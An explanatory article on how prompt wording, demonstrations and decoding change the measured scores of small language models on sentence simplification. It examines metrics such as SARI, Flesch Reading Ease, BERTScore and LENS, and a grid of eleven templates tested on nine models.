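# How Prompt Templates Change the Measured Performance of Language Models on a Text Generation Task

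## The task, the kinds of prompt and the scores

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers fixed by training, and on the prompt, which is the text it receives when used. A model not trained to simplify English sentences will still produce an attempt if the prompt describes the task, and the quality of the attempt depends partly on that description. This is a problem for ranking models by test score, because each score is measured with one particular wording, and a different wording might well have produced a different score.

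Text simplification is a convenient task for studying the effect of prompt wording because *Simplify-This* (Cohen, Bul and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven wordings on nine models and reported the score of every combination. The scores vary greatly between wordings, often in ways that make little sense until the reader knows how each score works. Some of the highest scores belong to outputs that no reader would call simplified.

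### A task with many right answers

Simplifying a sentence means rewriting it so that it is easier to read but keeps its meaning. The intended readers include language learners, children, and people with dyslexia or aphasia. *ASSET* (Alva-Manchego, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives three human rewrites of a sentence from Wikipedia: "Their eyes are quite small, and their visual acuity is poor." One writer replaced words but kept the structure: "Their eyes are very little, and their sight is inferior." Another split the sentence in two but kept the vocabulary: "Their eyes are quite small. Their visual acuity is poor as well." A third rephrased the whole sentence: "They have small eyes and poor eyesight."

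A program can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the model's letter with the answer key. The eyes sentence has no such key. The word-swapping rewrite and the fresh one share only the words "eyes" and "and", so a program that accepted only one of them would mark the other wrong. Researchers usually collect human rewrites, called references, and measure how close the model's output is to them.

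People do not agree on which references are best, though. Alva-Manchego and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare rewrites of 359 sentences from their own collection, whose writers could reword, split and delete freely, with rewrites of the same sentences from the older TurkCorpus, whose writers mostly replaced hard words. The workers preferred the freer rewrite for ease of reading 41.2% of the time and the older one 20.1%. For keeping the meaning, they preferred the older rewrite 37.9% of the time and the freer one 23.7%. Any single score for simplification therefore reflects a choice about how much loss of meaning to accept for easier reading.

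### Prompt templates

A prompt template is fixed wording with a slot for a test sentence. A program inserts each test sentence into the slot and sends the result to the model. The examples below show the eyes sentence in five kinds of template. Their wording is close to that of Cohen and colleagues, except for the demonstration, which is made up.

| Kind of template | What the model receives |
|---|---|
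| Zero-shot instruction | Simplify the following sentence so it is easy to understand: Their eyes are quite small, and their visual acuity is poor. |
| Demonstrations | Simplify the sentence. Complex: The physician administered the medication. Simple: The doctor gave the medicine. Complex: Their eyes are quite small, and their visual acuity is poor. Simple: |
| Reasoning cue | First list the words that make this sentence hard to read. Then rewrite it in simpler language: Their eyes are quite small, and their visual acuity is poor. |
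| Readability target | Rewrite the sentence so that it reaches a Flesch Reading Ease score of at least 80: Their eyes are quite small, and their visual acuity is poor. |
| Content-preservation constraint | Simplify the sentence, but preserve all factual details exactly: Their eyes are quite small, and their visual acuity is poor. |

A zero-shot instruction describes the task without giving a worked example. A few-shot prompt includes demonstrations, which are worked pairs of input and output. Cohen and colleagues used the same three pairs for every model. The template also includes the layout. In *BLESS*, a test of 44 models, Kew, Chi and colleagues (2023) wrote two few-shot prompts that differed only in whether the pairs appeared on labeled lines or as ordinary prose.

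A reasoning cue, also known as a chain-of-thought cue, is an instruction to work through steps before answering. In simplification, a model that follows the cue in the table first prints a list of hard words, which becomes part of the scored text unless someone removes it. Cohen and colleagues say that all their templates include an instruction to output only the simplified sentence, but in the wordings they print, only the few-shot template does.

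A readability target is the school grade, formula score or language-learner level (such as B1) that the output should reach. Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales (2023), in *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?*, also aimed at formula scores but put each one into words, such as "5th grade school level", because they thought the models had no inherent understanding of the formula. A content-preservation constraint is an instruction to keep all the facts or the whole meaning.

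The actual templates mix these ingredients, so a difference between two templates' scores can seldom be attributed to just one. P4, the fifth of the eleven (numbering starts at P0), belongs to three kinds: it has no examples, requires common words "suitable for a B1 (intermediate) non-native reader", and includes an instruction to keep all the original information. Others call for words that people learn early in life, shorter sentences, or brief clarifications for learners of English. P0 is the simplest, with only "Simplify:" and the sentence.

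### Pretrained, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models

The same template may be given to models trained in very different ways. A pretrained-only model has learned from large amounts of general text, through exercises such as restoring missing or damaged passages, but has not been trained to follow instructions. BART and most versions of T5, two model families from 2019 and 2020, are close to this type. Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that the model can follow new ones; Flan-T5 is T5 with this training added. A fine-tuned model has had further training on example pairs for the task being tested. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned all nine of their models on about 124,000 pairs of ordinary and simple sentences, each with the prefix "Simplify:", so P0 serves as their control.

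"Untuned" covers both pretrained-only and instruction-tuned models, since neither kind was trained on the task being tested. Flan-T5 is labeled untuned because Kew and colleagues found no mention of simplification in the published description of its training data. Two of the nine models, Pegasus-xsum and the study's version of ProphetNet, are less clear cases because they had already had extra training on summarizing news, a related task. They still count as untuned for simplification.

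All nine models have fewer than a billion parameters (weights), so they are far smaller than the assistants most people now use.

### SARI

SARI, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the score that simplification researchers report most often. It compares the output with the source and the references, and counts the words the model added, kept and deleted. In a simple example that counts only single words and uses one reference, the source is "His acuity is poor", the reference is "His eyesight is bad", and the model's output is "His eyesight is poor".

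Precision is the share of the model's moves that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's moves that the model also makes. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Part | The model | The reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | eyesight | eyesight, bad | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Keep | his, is, poor | his, is | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 |
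| Delete | acuity | acuity, poor | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

SARI is the average of the three parts times 100, so this output scores 71.1. The original definition uses precision alone for deletions, which gives the same output 82.2. Kew and colleagues describe the version that uses F1 for all three parts. The two versions differ by 11 points here, so it makes sense to check which one the software uses before comparing SARI scores from different papers. The full score repeats the count for runs of two, three and four words and averages the results.

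The weakness shows up when the toy model's output is useless. If the model copies the source, it adds and deletes nothing, so those parts are zero. The keep part is 0.67 because half of what it kept was right, and SARI is 22.2. If the model instead writes "yes yes yes yes", the add and keep parts are zero. But it has deleted every source word, including the two that the reference deleted, so the F1 for deletion is 0.67 and SARI is again 22.2.

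Something similar happens with real models. On ASSET, BART-base with the bare prompt "Simplify:" returned 93% of the sentences unchanged and got a SARI of 21.44. T5-base with the reasoning cue got 23.03, although its text had almost no resemblance to the references by the similarity score described below. T5-large with demonstrations got 36.18, slightly above the 35.41 of its fine-tuned version, although it scored far lower than that version on two other measures.

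In *LENS*, Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) deliberately damaged unchanged sentences by dropping a tenth of the words, scrambling a twentieth of them, or putting a period in the middle. The damaged versions got higher SARI scores than the intact copies. Alva-Manchego and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between SARI and human ratings of simplicity.

### The Flesch formulas

Two older formulas need no references at all. They use only the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word:

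Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Grade Level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease means easier text. Grade Level runs the other way and stands for a US school grade. The eyes sentence has 11 words and 16 syllables, so its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 11.165 − 123.055 = 72.6 and its Grade Level is 4.29 + 17.16 − 15.59 = 5.9. Two of the human rewrites give these figures:

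| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 11 | 1 | 16 | 72.6 | 5.9 |
| "Their eyes are quite small. Their visual acuity is poor as well." | 12 | 2 | 17 | 80.9 | 3.5 |
| "They have small eyes and poor eyesight." | 7 | 1 | 8 | 103.0 | 0.6 |

The formulas disagree slightly about the source sentence. Its Reading Ease is between 70 and 80, which means seventh grade in the standard table that Farajidizaji and colleagues reprint, while the Grade Level formula puts it just under sixth. A bigger worry is that splitting the sentence with one period raises its Reading Ease past a target of 80, even though the split version still contains "visual acuity", the only hard phrase.

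Neither formula accounts for word order or meaning. "Eyesight poor and eyes small have they" also scores 103.0, and a string of one-syllable, one-word sentences reaches the lowest possible Grade Level, −3.40. Kew and colleagues checked model outputs by hand and accepted 72% of those from the five systems with the best SARI as valid simplifications, compared with 34.67% from the five systems with the best Grade Level. Of the outputs from the Grade Level group, 36% contained invented content.

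### BERTScore

BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, whereas SARI counts only exact word matches. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so that "sight" and "eyesight" get similar lists. Precision is the average similarity between each word of the output and its closest match in the reference. Recall is calculated the same way, starting from each word of the reference, and most simplification papers report the F1 of the two. Software often rescales the result so that unrelated texts score near zero or slightly below.

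A source sentence already resembles its references, so a model that changes nothing scores well. Kew and colleagues compared BERTScore with the letter-by-letter similarity between output and source, and found a strong positive correlation on all their test sets. Cohen and colleagues report that BART-base had a BERTScore of 90.80 on ASSET when it copied 93% of its inputs, and 85.57 after fine-tuning, when it copied almost none. Maddela and colleagues also describe an output that contains an invented fact but keeps its high score because most of the words still match.

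### LENS

LENS is a model trained to predict human ratings of simplifications. To train it, Maddela and colleagues collected 12,000 ratings of 2,400 simplifications by 24 systems and adjusted them for strict and lenient raters. LENS predicts the rating from the source, the output and a reference. When there are several references, it takes the highest prediction, so an output needs to resemble only one of them. The final scale runs from 0 to 100, where 50 corresponds to the average rating in the training data and 84 to one standard deviation above it.

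LENS agreed best with human judgment on 60 newer and longer Wikipedia sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.331, against 0.149 for SARI and 0.112 for BERTScore. This correlation is the number of pairs a score puts in the same order as humans do, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. LENS therefore ordered only about two in three pairs correctly, and SARI about 57 in 100, compared with 50 in 100 by chance.

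LENS can give high scores to unchanged copies because the raters whose scores it was trained on did the same. They gave copies an average of 76.8 out of 100, more than they gave several working systems. That average corresponds to about 54 on the LENS scale. On ASSET, BART-base, which copied its input, scored 60.05, while its fine-tuned version, which edited nearly everything, scored 43.88. Fluent text that drifts off the subject can apparently get a high LENS score too. Pegasus-xsum with the reasoning cue had a BERTScore of 12.34 but a LENS of 65.49, higher than the 62.46 of its fine-tuned version. The training ratings all concerned English sentences from Wikipedia, so a LENS score on medical text is an extrapolation.

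### Copy rate

The copy rate is the share of outputs identical to their inputs. Cohen and colleagues call it the identical ratio and flag any value above 0.50 as copy-heavy. They ignore differences in spacing and, for ProphetNet, which writes only in lowercase, differences in capitalization. As a rough baseline, exact copies make up 0.4% of the human-written rewrites in ASSET and 16.3% of those in TurkCorpus.

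This measure is the easiest to understand but also the crudest, since a model that moves one comma is not counted as copying. A low value is not necessarily good either. Cohen and colleagues warn that zero can mean the model repeated parts of the prompt or wrote something unrelated. Under their eleven templates, T5-large copied at most 1% of the ASSET sentences, but its LENS score stayed below 11.

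### The three test sets

Cohen and colleagues ran every template on three collections. ASSET supplies 359 test sentences from Wikipedia with ten references each. Crowdworkers wrote the references after passing a qualification test that 58 of 100 candidates failed. Because the task has many right answers, ten references give a model's output more chances to match one.

*Med-EASi* (Basu, Vasu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,979 pairs of short medical texts, with one version for professionals and one for lay readers. Of these pairs, 300 are used for testing, and each text has a single reference. The lay versions are slightly longer than the originals, averaging 27.4 words against 26.5, because simplifying medical text often means explaining it. They are still not very easy to read, with an average Grade Level of 10.5, compared with 12.5 for the originals.

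OneStopEnglish consists of news articles from *The Guardian* that teachers rewrote at three levels for adult learners of English. Cohen and colleagues use 2,178 sentence pairs, with the advanced version as the source and the elementary version as the only reference. *OneStopEnglish corpus* (Vajjala and Lučić, 2018) reports 2,166 such pairs. A program paired sentences whose similarity was between 0.7 and 0.95. Heavily rewritten sentences would have fallen outside that range, so the references tend to be light edits.

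Because of these differences, a score on one set is not a reliable guide to the score on another. Given only the prompt "Simplify:", BART-base returned 93% of the ASSET sentences, 86% of the medical texts and 93% of the news sentences unchanged, but its BERTScores were 90.80, 47.63 and 81.10 respectively.

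## Why different wording changes what a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of the steps:

P(output | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

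Every factor depends on the prompt (here, the filled-in template), so changing the wording can change every probability. Whether the text also changes depends on the decoding method, the rule for choosing words from those probabilities.

### From a small shift to a different sentence

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model has so far copied "Their eyes are quite small, and their" from the sentence about eyes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the next word can only be the source word "visual" or the easier word "sight".

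| | "visual" (copy) | "sight" (rewrite) | Ending under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.52 | 0.48 | "visual acuity is poor." |
| Template B | 0.48 | 0.52 | "sight is very bad." |

Template A gives an exact copy and template B a rewrite, although the probabilities differ by only four points. If the probability of "visual" fell much further, from 0.95 to 0.55, the model would still copy the sentence because "visual" would still be the most likely word. A small change in a model's probabilities can therefore affect the scores of greedy outputs more than a large one. If the top two words are almost equally likely in many of a test set's sentences, one template can change most of those outputs in the same direction, and the average score changes a lot.

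Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. In the example, the model would copy in about 52 of 100 runs under template A and about 48 of 100 under template B, so the average scores would be nearly the same.

Beam search keeps several partial outputs and finally returns the one with the highest total probability. It can favor copying even where greedy decoding does not. A copy tends to become more certain as it goes on, since "acuity" is almost sure to follow "visual". A rewrite keeps reaching points where several good words share the probability. These made-up figures continue the example under template B:

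| Step | Copy | Probability | Product so far | Rewrite | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visual | 0.48 | 0.48 | sight | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | acuity | 0.98 | 0.47 | is | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 3 | is | 0.95 | 0.45 | very | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 4 | poor | 0.95 | 0.42 | bad | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Greedy decoding picks "sight" at the first step and cannot change it later. A beam search with two candidates still has the copy at step 4 and returns it, because the copy is almost four times as probable as the rewrite. The rewrites have a combined probability of 0.52, which is higher than the copy's, but it is split among "very bad", "poor", "weak" and other wordings.

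### What a model does by default

Training sets the probabilities of a model's possible outputs, and the template shifts them. BART was trained to restore damaged text, so copying is the natural result when the input is already intact. This is consistent with BART-base often returning its input when the prompt is only "Simplify:". Pegasus was trained to write sentences that had been removed from documents, and Pegasus-xsum was later trained on news summaries. A single sentence with an instruction in front resembles neither task, which may be why some of Pegasus-xsum's outputs drift off the subject. Instruction tuning makes Flan-T5 more likely to edit the text when the prompt contains a word such as "simplify".

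These explanations are plausible, but the models also differ in design and training data. Comparing T5 with Flan-T5 is fairer than comparing BART with Flan-T5, because T5 and Flan-T5 are closely related.

Instruction tuning does not guarantee that a model grasps what a prompt means. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no. For example, "I have to work" means no in reply to a party invitation. Without demonstrations, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 got 60.8% right, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 86.2% for people. Ruis and colleagues attribute such results partly to the kind of tuning. Flan-T5 learned from instructions written for whole datasets, while the models that did much better had mostly learned from a separate instruction for each example.

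They also tried six templates on every model. Flan-T5's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across the templates, compared with 7.0 for T0, another instruction-tuned model. The standard deviation for BlenderBot, a model tuned on dialogue, was just 0.3 points, but its average accuracy was 53.4%, and a model that is close to guessing under every template will look stable.

### Instructions that do not describe the task

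In 2021, many researchers assumed that prompts, which look like instructions to a person, worked in the same way on models. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this assumption on entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories. Some asked the right question, such as whether the second text was a justified conclusion. Others asked a related but wrong question (is this a paraphrase?) or a completely wrong one (is this sports news?). The rest put an unrelated remark between the two texts, or nothing at all.

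Models learned as fast with the unrelated remarks as with proper instructions, but generally did far worse with nothing between the texts. In most of these runs, however, training adjusted the model's weights on 4 to 256 examples, so the model could adapt to a strange template. The exception was GPT-3, whose weights stayed fixed and whose prompt contained 16 examples. It still did about equally well with every category of template except the empty one.

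The runs without examples are closer to ordinary prompting. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the texts were grammatical, so it would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar. Even so, T0++ was the only model whose average accuracy was significantly higher with proper instructions than with each of the other categories of template. It had trained on more datasets than the other versions of T0, so broader instruction tuning may have made it more responsive to what the instructions mean.

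The answer words affected accuracy more than the instruction did. Webson and Pavlick trained ALBERT, a smaller model, on 32 examples. Its median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" stood for entailment and "no" for its absence than when the two were swapped. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the result to simplification. In the entailment task, the model can partly infer what the answer should be about from the two texts and the choice between "yes" and "no". A sentence to be simplified comes with no such choice, so the model depends more on the instruction.

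### The order of the demonstrations

Demonstrations also shift a model's probabilities, sometimes in ways that have little to do with the task. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four film reviews marked positive or negative and asked it to classify new ones. Reordering the four reviews could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

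They traced such swings to three biases. The first favors the most frequent answer in the prompt. The second favors answers near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The third favors words that are common in the pretraining data. In a test with equal numbers of texts on each topic, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

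The model's probabilities often contained enough information to choose the right answer, but the threshold between answers was wrong. To correct this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the test review with "N/A", which has no sentiment, and found that with one prompt the model still gave "positive" a probability of 0.618 and "negative" 0.382. They then divided each answer's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 0.60 for positive and 0.40 for negative. The corrected values are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

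Some of their tests asked for names or short phrases instead of labels. When the model had to complete facts, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the four demonstrations, although only 24.7% should have. It overused the last demonstration's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first one's by 8.5. A similar bias might carry phrases from the demonstrations into the output in simplification, but the finding may not transfer, because these answers were one token long and simplification requires rewriting a whole sentence.

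In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that the correction improved accuracy but left large differences between example orders. They tried all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order scored 88.7% on the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters but 51.6% on the one with 0.8 billion. The rankings of the orders on the smallest and largest GPT-3 models they tested had a correlation of only 0.05, so an order that works well for one model may not work well for another.

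They also noticed that bad orders usually made a model give nearly every input the same label. Choosing orders that spread the predicted labels more evenly improved results by a relative 13% across eleven classification tasks. The method needs a fixed set of labels, so it has no direct equivalent for free text.

Later work confirms that order matters, though typical effects are much smaller than the best-known extremes. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders, on models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 Nano. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.97 points across orders and 2.25 across sets. On mathematics problems, the choice of demonstrations mattered 46% more than their order. The best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another. Li and colleagues call these problems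 generation tasks, but they scored only whether the final answer was right.

### Demonstrations with wrong answers

Perhaps the most surprising early result was that models' scores fell little when the demonstrations had random labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, each with two ways of computing the answer, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. When random labels replaced the correct ones in 16 demonstrations, nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

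Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how inputs and answers are laid out.

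Later studies narrowed this conclusion. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that in some cases correct labels made a much bigger difference than they did on average. When *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) used demonstrations that resembled the test input, random labels significantly reduced performance on almost all datasets.

Model size also affects how closely a model follows its demonstrations. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the researchers reversed all the labels in the demonstrations but not in the answer key, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below chance, which was 50%. Large models fell well below that level, while small ones lost only a little accuracy. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Small models evidently relied more on what they already associated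 with the labels. The nine simplification models are small by these standards.

None of these experiments tested simplification demonstrations that contain bad rewrites, so the quality of those demonstrations may still matter. In classification, a wrong label such as "negative" is still one of the possible answers, but a simplification demonstration contains a whole rewritten sentence, whose length, vocabulary and faithfulness to the source may all influence the new text.

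### Distance between prompts inside the model

The older experiments changed a prompt and observed the answer. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) examined what happens inside the model in between. A model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning. Liu and Chu studied how much the log probability of a given next token differs between the two prompts.

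The derivation has two steps. If h₀ and h₁ are close, the function that leads from hidden state to log probability is nearly straight between them, so

log P(token | h₁) − log P(token | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log probability responds to each number in h₀. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard rule about products of vectors, then gives an upper limit:

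|difference in log probability| ≤ length of g × length of (h₁ − h₀)

If the right side is close to zero, the two prompts must give the token almost the same probability. Liu and Chu measured both lengths in eleven models of up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. An image classifier they examined for comparison mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because the models move the hidden states of equivalent prompts apart.

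The mathematics does not fully support this conclusion, because a high upper limit makes a large difference possible but does not produce one. The straight-line approximation also holds only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven as well. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1 before measuring distances, but the vectors that were 70 apart cannot have been scaled this way, since two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Hidden states in language models often get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance between them even if their directions stayed the same.

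Liu and Chu obtained more direct evidence by running one prompt, replacing its hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt, and letting the model finish. Without the replacement, the average difference in log probability between the prompts in Qwen1.5-4B was 2.49, a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three quarters, a factor of about 2. The wording therefore affects the output through these hidden states. But making two states identical would bring the outputs of almost any network closer, so the experiment does not show that language models are unusual in separating equivalent prompts.

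Liu and Chu also report that the template usually explained more of the variation in the answer's raw score than the question did. But their templates differ in more than wording. Some end with "Answer:", which makes a letter an obvious next token, and others stop after the last option.

### Interactions among the words of the input

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how words in the question combine to support an answer, and whether the same combinations matter when the template changes.

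An interaction is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its smaller parts. Their example is the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. To measure the interaction, a program hides one or both words behind a placeholder and records v, the log odds that the model gives to the correct token:

I(green, hand) = v(both visible) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

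In a made-up example, the score is 2.0 with both words, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The interaction is 1.5, which is what remains of the full score after subtracting the two words' separate effects. For longer inputs, the calculation uses every possible group of words, so ten words require 1,024 versions of the input.

Qin and colleagues prove that the interactions always add up to the model's score. This follows from algebra for any function, so it does not show that the model reasons by combining these groups. They also find that the strongest 3% to 5% of the interactions reproduce the score closely, which is better evidence.

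They then compared interactions across five templates that differ only in details such as whether they use "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". For a question asking which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed after such an edit, from 0.62 to 0.61. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

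To summarize these changes, Qin and colleagues took each strong interaction, divided the difference between its two values by their average size, and averaged the results. The measure runs from 0, for no change, to 2, for a reversal of sign. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. An interaction that kept its sign would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its strength to reach even the lowest of these scores. In the examples they examined closely, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The way input words contribute to an answer can therefore change considerably without changing the answer itself.

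Instruction-tuned models were almost always more stable than their base versions, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same series. Models that use all their weights for every token were generally more stable than those that use only some of them. Adding demonstrations also improved stability, with most of the gain usually coming from the first one. The improvement was mainly in interactions among small numbers of words, which were already the most stable. Stability is separate from accuracy, and these findings don't contradict the results on example order because this comparison varied the template's format rather than the order of the examples.

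The two 2026 analyses only partly agree. Qin and colleagues measured the distance between final hidden states and found no consistent difference between base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning reduced the distance from 75.12 to 66.51 in Llama-2-7B but increased it from 17.35 to 19.69 in Llama-2-13B. This counts against using distance alone to measure sensitivity. However, Liu and Chu's limit also includes the gradient, and within each model series the limit rose and fell with an existing measure based on changes in correctness.

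Both papers include some open-ended tasks. Liu and Chu used Alpaca, a collection of instructions with written responses, but took only the last token of each reference response as the target. On Alpaca, typing errors moved the hidden states most, followed by changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and then by paraphrases. They ran the replacement experiment only on multiple-choice questions. Qin and colleagues repeated their analysis on Dolly-15k, which includes summaries and open questions, mainly with Llama-2 models. The same four factors reduced sensitivity, including sensitivity to paraphrasing or reordering the instruction itself.

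These tests are closer to simplification, but both papers still measure the probabilities of particular tokens rather than compare complete texts. In a rewritten sentence, the first word that differs becomes part of the context for all the words after it. Liu and Chu leave generation over several steps to future work.

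## Eleven templates tested on the same nine models

Cohen and colleagues scored the texts that nine models generated with eleven templates on three test sets, and published all 297 results. Most of the results were failures. On ASSET, 29 of the 99 combinations of model and template returned more than half of the sentences unchanged. Another 42 had a BERTScore below 50, although eight of the nine models score between 84 and 88 after fine-tuning. The cutoff of 50 is arbitrary, but it gives a fair idea of how rarely a template produced usable simplifications. Of the remaining 28 combinations, 17 used one of the two Flan-T5 models, the only models with instruction tuning.

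### How the study worked

All nine models are encoder-decoders, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another part writes the output. The smallest is BART-base, with 139 million parameters. The others are T5-base (223 million), Flan-T5-base (248 million), ProphetNet (391 million), BART-large (406 million), Pegasus-xsum (570 million), Pegasus-large (571 million), T5-large (738 million) and Flan-T5-large (783 million). Cohen and colleagues chose small models because they also wanted to fine-tune them all on a limited budget.

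Every template was tested with the same decoding settings, which were beam search with four candidates, a limit of 64 output tokens, and no repeated three-token sequences. Decoding used no random sampling, so differences between templates do not come from randomness in generation. Small differences may still depend on which sentences are in the test set, and the tables give no margins of error.

| Template | Strategy | Instruction, slightly shortened |
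|---|---|---|
| P0 | Control | Simplify |
| P1 | Zero-shot instruction | Simplify the sentence so it is easy to understand, keeping the original meaning |
| P2 | Demonstrations | Simplify with common words, keep the meaning, output only the simplified sentence; three worked pairs follow |
| P3 | Reasoning cue | First list the words or phrases that make the sentence hard to read, then rewrite it in simpler language without changing its meaning |
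| P4 | Common words | Rewrite with common words for a B1 reader; keep all original information |
| P5 | Early-learned words | Rewrite with familiar words that people learn early, avoiding abstract or rare terms; preserve the meaning |
| P6 | Sentence splitting | Rewrite in simpler words and split long clauses into shorter sentences; keep the same meaning |
| P7 | Transformation cues | Apply common simplification transformations, such as replacing complex words or splitting clauses, while keeping grammar and meaning |
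| P8 | Readability target | Rewrite to reach a Flesch Reading Ease of at least 80 (about grade 6), without losing information |
| P9 | Learners of English | Rewrite with frequent words and no idioms, adding brief clarifications if needed; keep the meaning the same |
| P10 | Content preservation | Simplify for readability, but preserve all factual details (entities, quantities, relations) exactly |

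The three demonstrations in P2 mostly replace hard words with easier ones, and none splits a sentence in two. In one, "The committee reached a unanimous decision after extensive deliberations" becomes "The group agreed after talking for a long time." In another, an ancient manuscript in a climate-controlled archive becomes an old book in a special room, and in the third, an economic downturn becomes a bad economy.

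### What copies and human rewrites score

SARI runs from 0 to 100 in theory, but the useful range on ASSET is much narrower. Dehghan, Kumar and Golab (2022), in *GRS*, presented a program that simplifies sentences by paraphrasing them and deleting phrases. For comparison, they also scored exact copies of the ASSET test sentences and scored each human reference against the others. They used EASSE, the same scoring software as Cohen and colleagues.

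| Text | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI | Grade Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.00 | 62.20 | 0.00 | 20.73 | 10.02 |
| Human rewrites | 10.17 | 65.73 | 58.76 | 44.89 | 6.49 |
| GRS, deletion only | 0.89 | 50.50 | 62.32 | 37.90 | 4.17 |

SARI is the average of the first three columns, so a copy gets 62.20 / 3 = 20.73. Human rewrites score 24.16 points more, and 19.59 of those points come from the delete part. Even people get a low add score, presumably because each writer picks different new words.

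Deleting is therefore the easiest way to raise SARI. The deletion-only version of GRS added almost nothing that the references contained, but it scored 37.90, close to the best fine-tuned model in the grid (38.01). It filtered out sentences that were ungrammatical or had drifted too far from the source. SARI has no such filter, so output with those faults can score just as high.

### Flan-T5-base under every template

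Flan-T5-base shows the effect of wording most clearly because it usually produces readable text. These are its results on ASSET:

| Template | SARI | Copy rate | Grade Level | BERTScore | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0, "Simplify:" | 36.23 | 13% | 6.91 | 58.13 | 41.14 |
| P1, plain instruction | 24.66 | 75% | 9.72 | 90.17 | 60.62 |
| P2, demonstrations | 31.30 | 31% | 9.19 | 87.69 | 62.90 |
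| P3, reasoning cue | 31.20 | 35% | 9.25 | 88.50 | 62.96 |
| P4, common words | 33.37 | 31% | 8.62 | 88.67 | 64.53 |
| P5, early-learned words | 29.24 | 47% | 9.43 | 89.32 | 62.17 |
| P6, sentence splitting | 34.32 | 23% | 8.71 | 88.27 | 64.47 |
| P7, transformation cues | 24.69 | 74% | 9.67 | 89.24 | 60.31 |
| P8, readability target | 31.89 | 38% | 9.10 | 89.04 | 63.59 |
| P9, learners of English | 31.20 | 38% | 9.13 | 88.97 | 62.98 |
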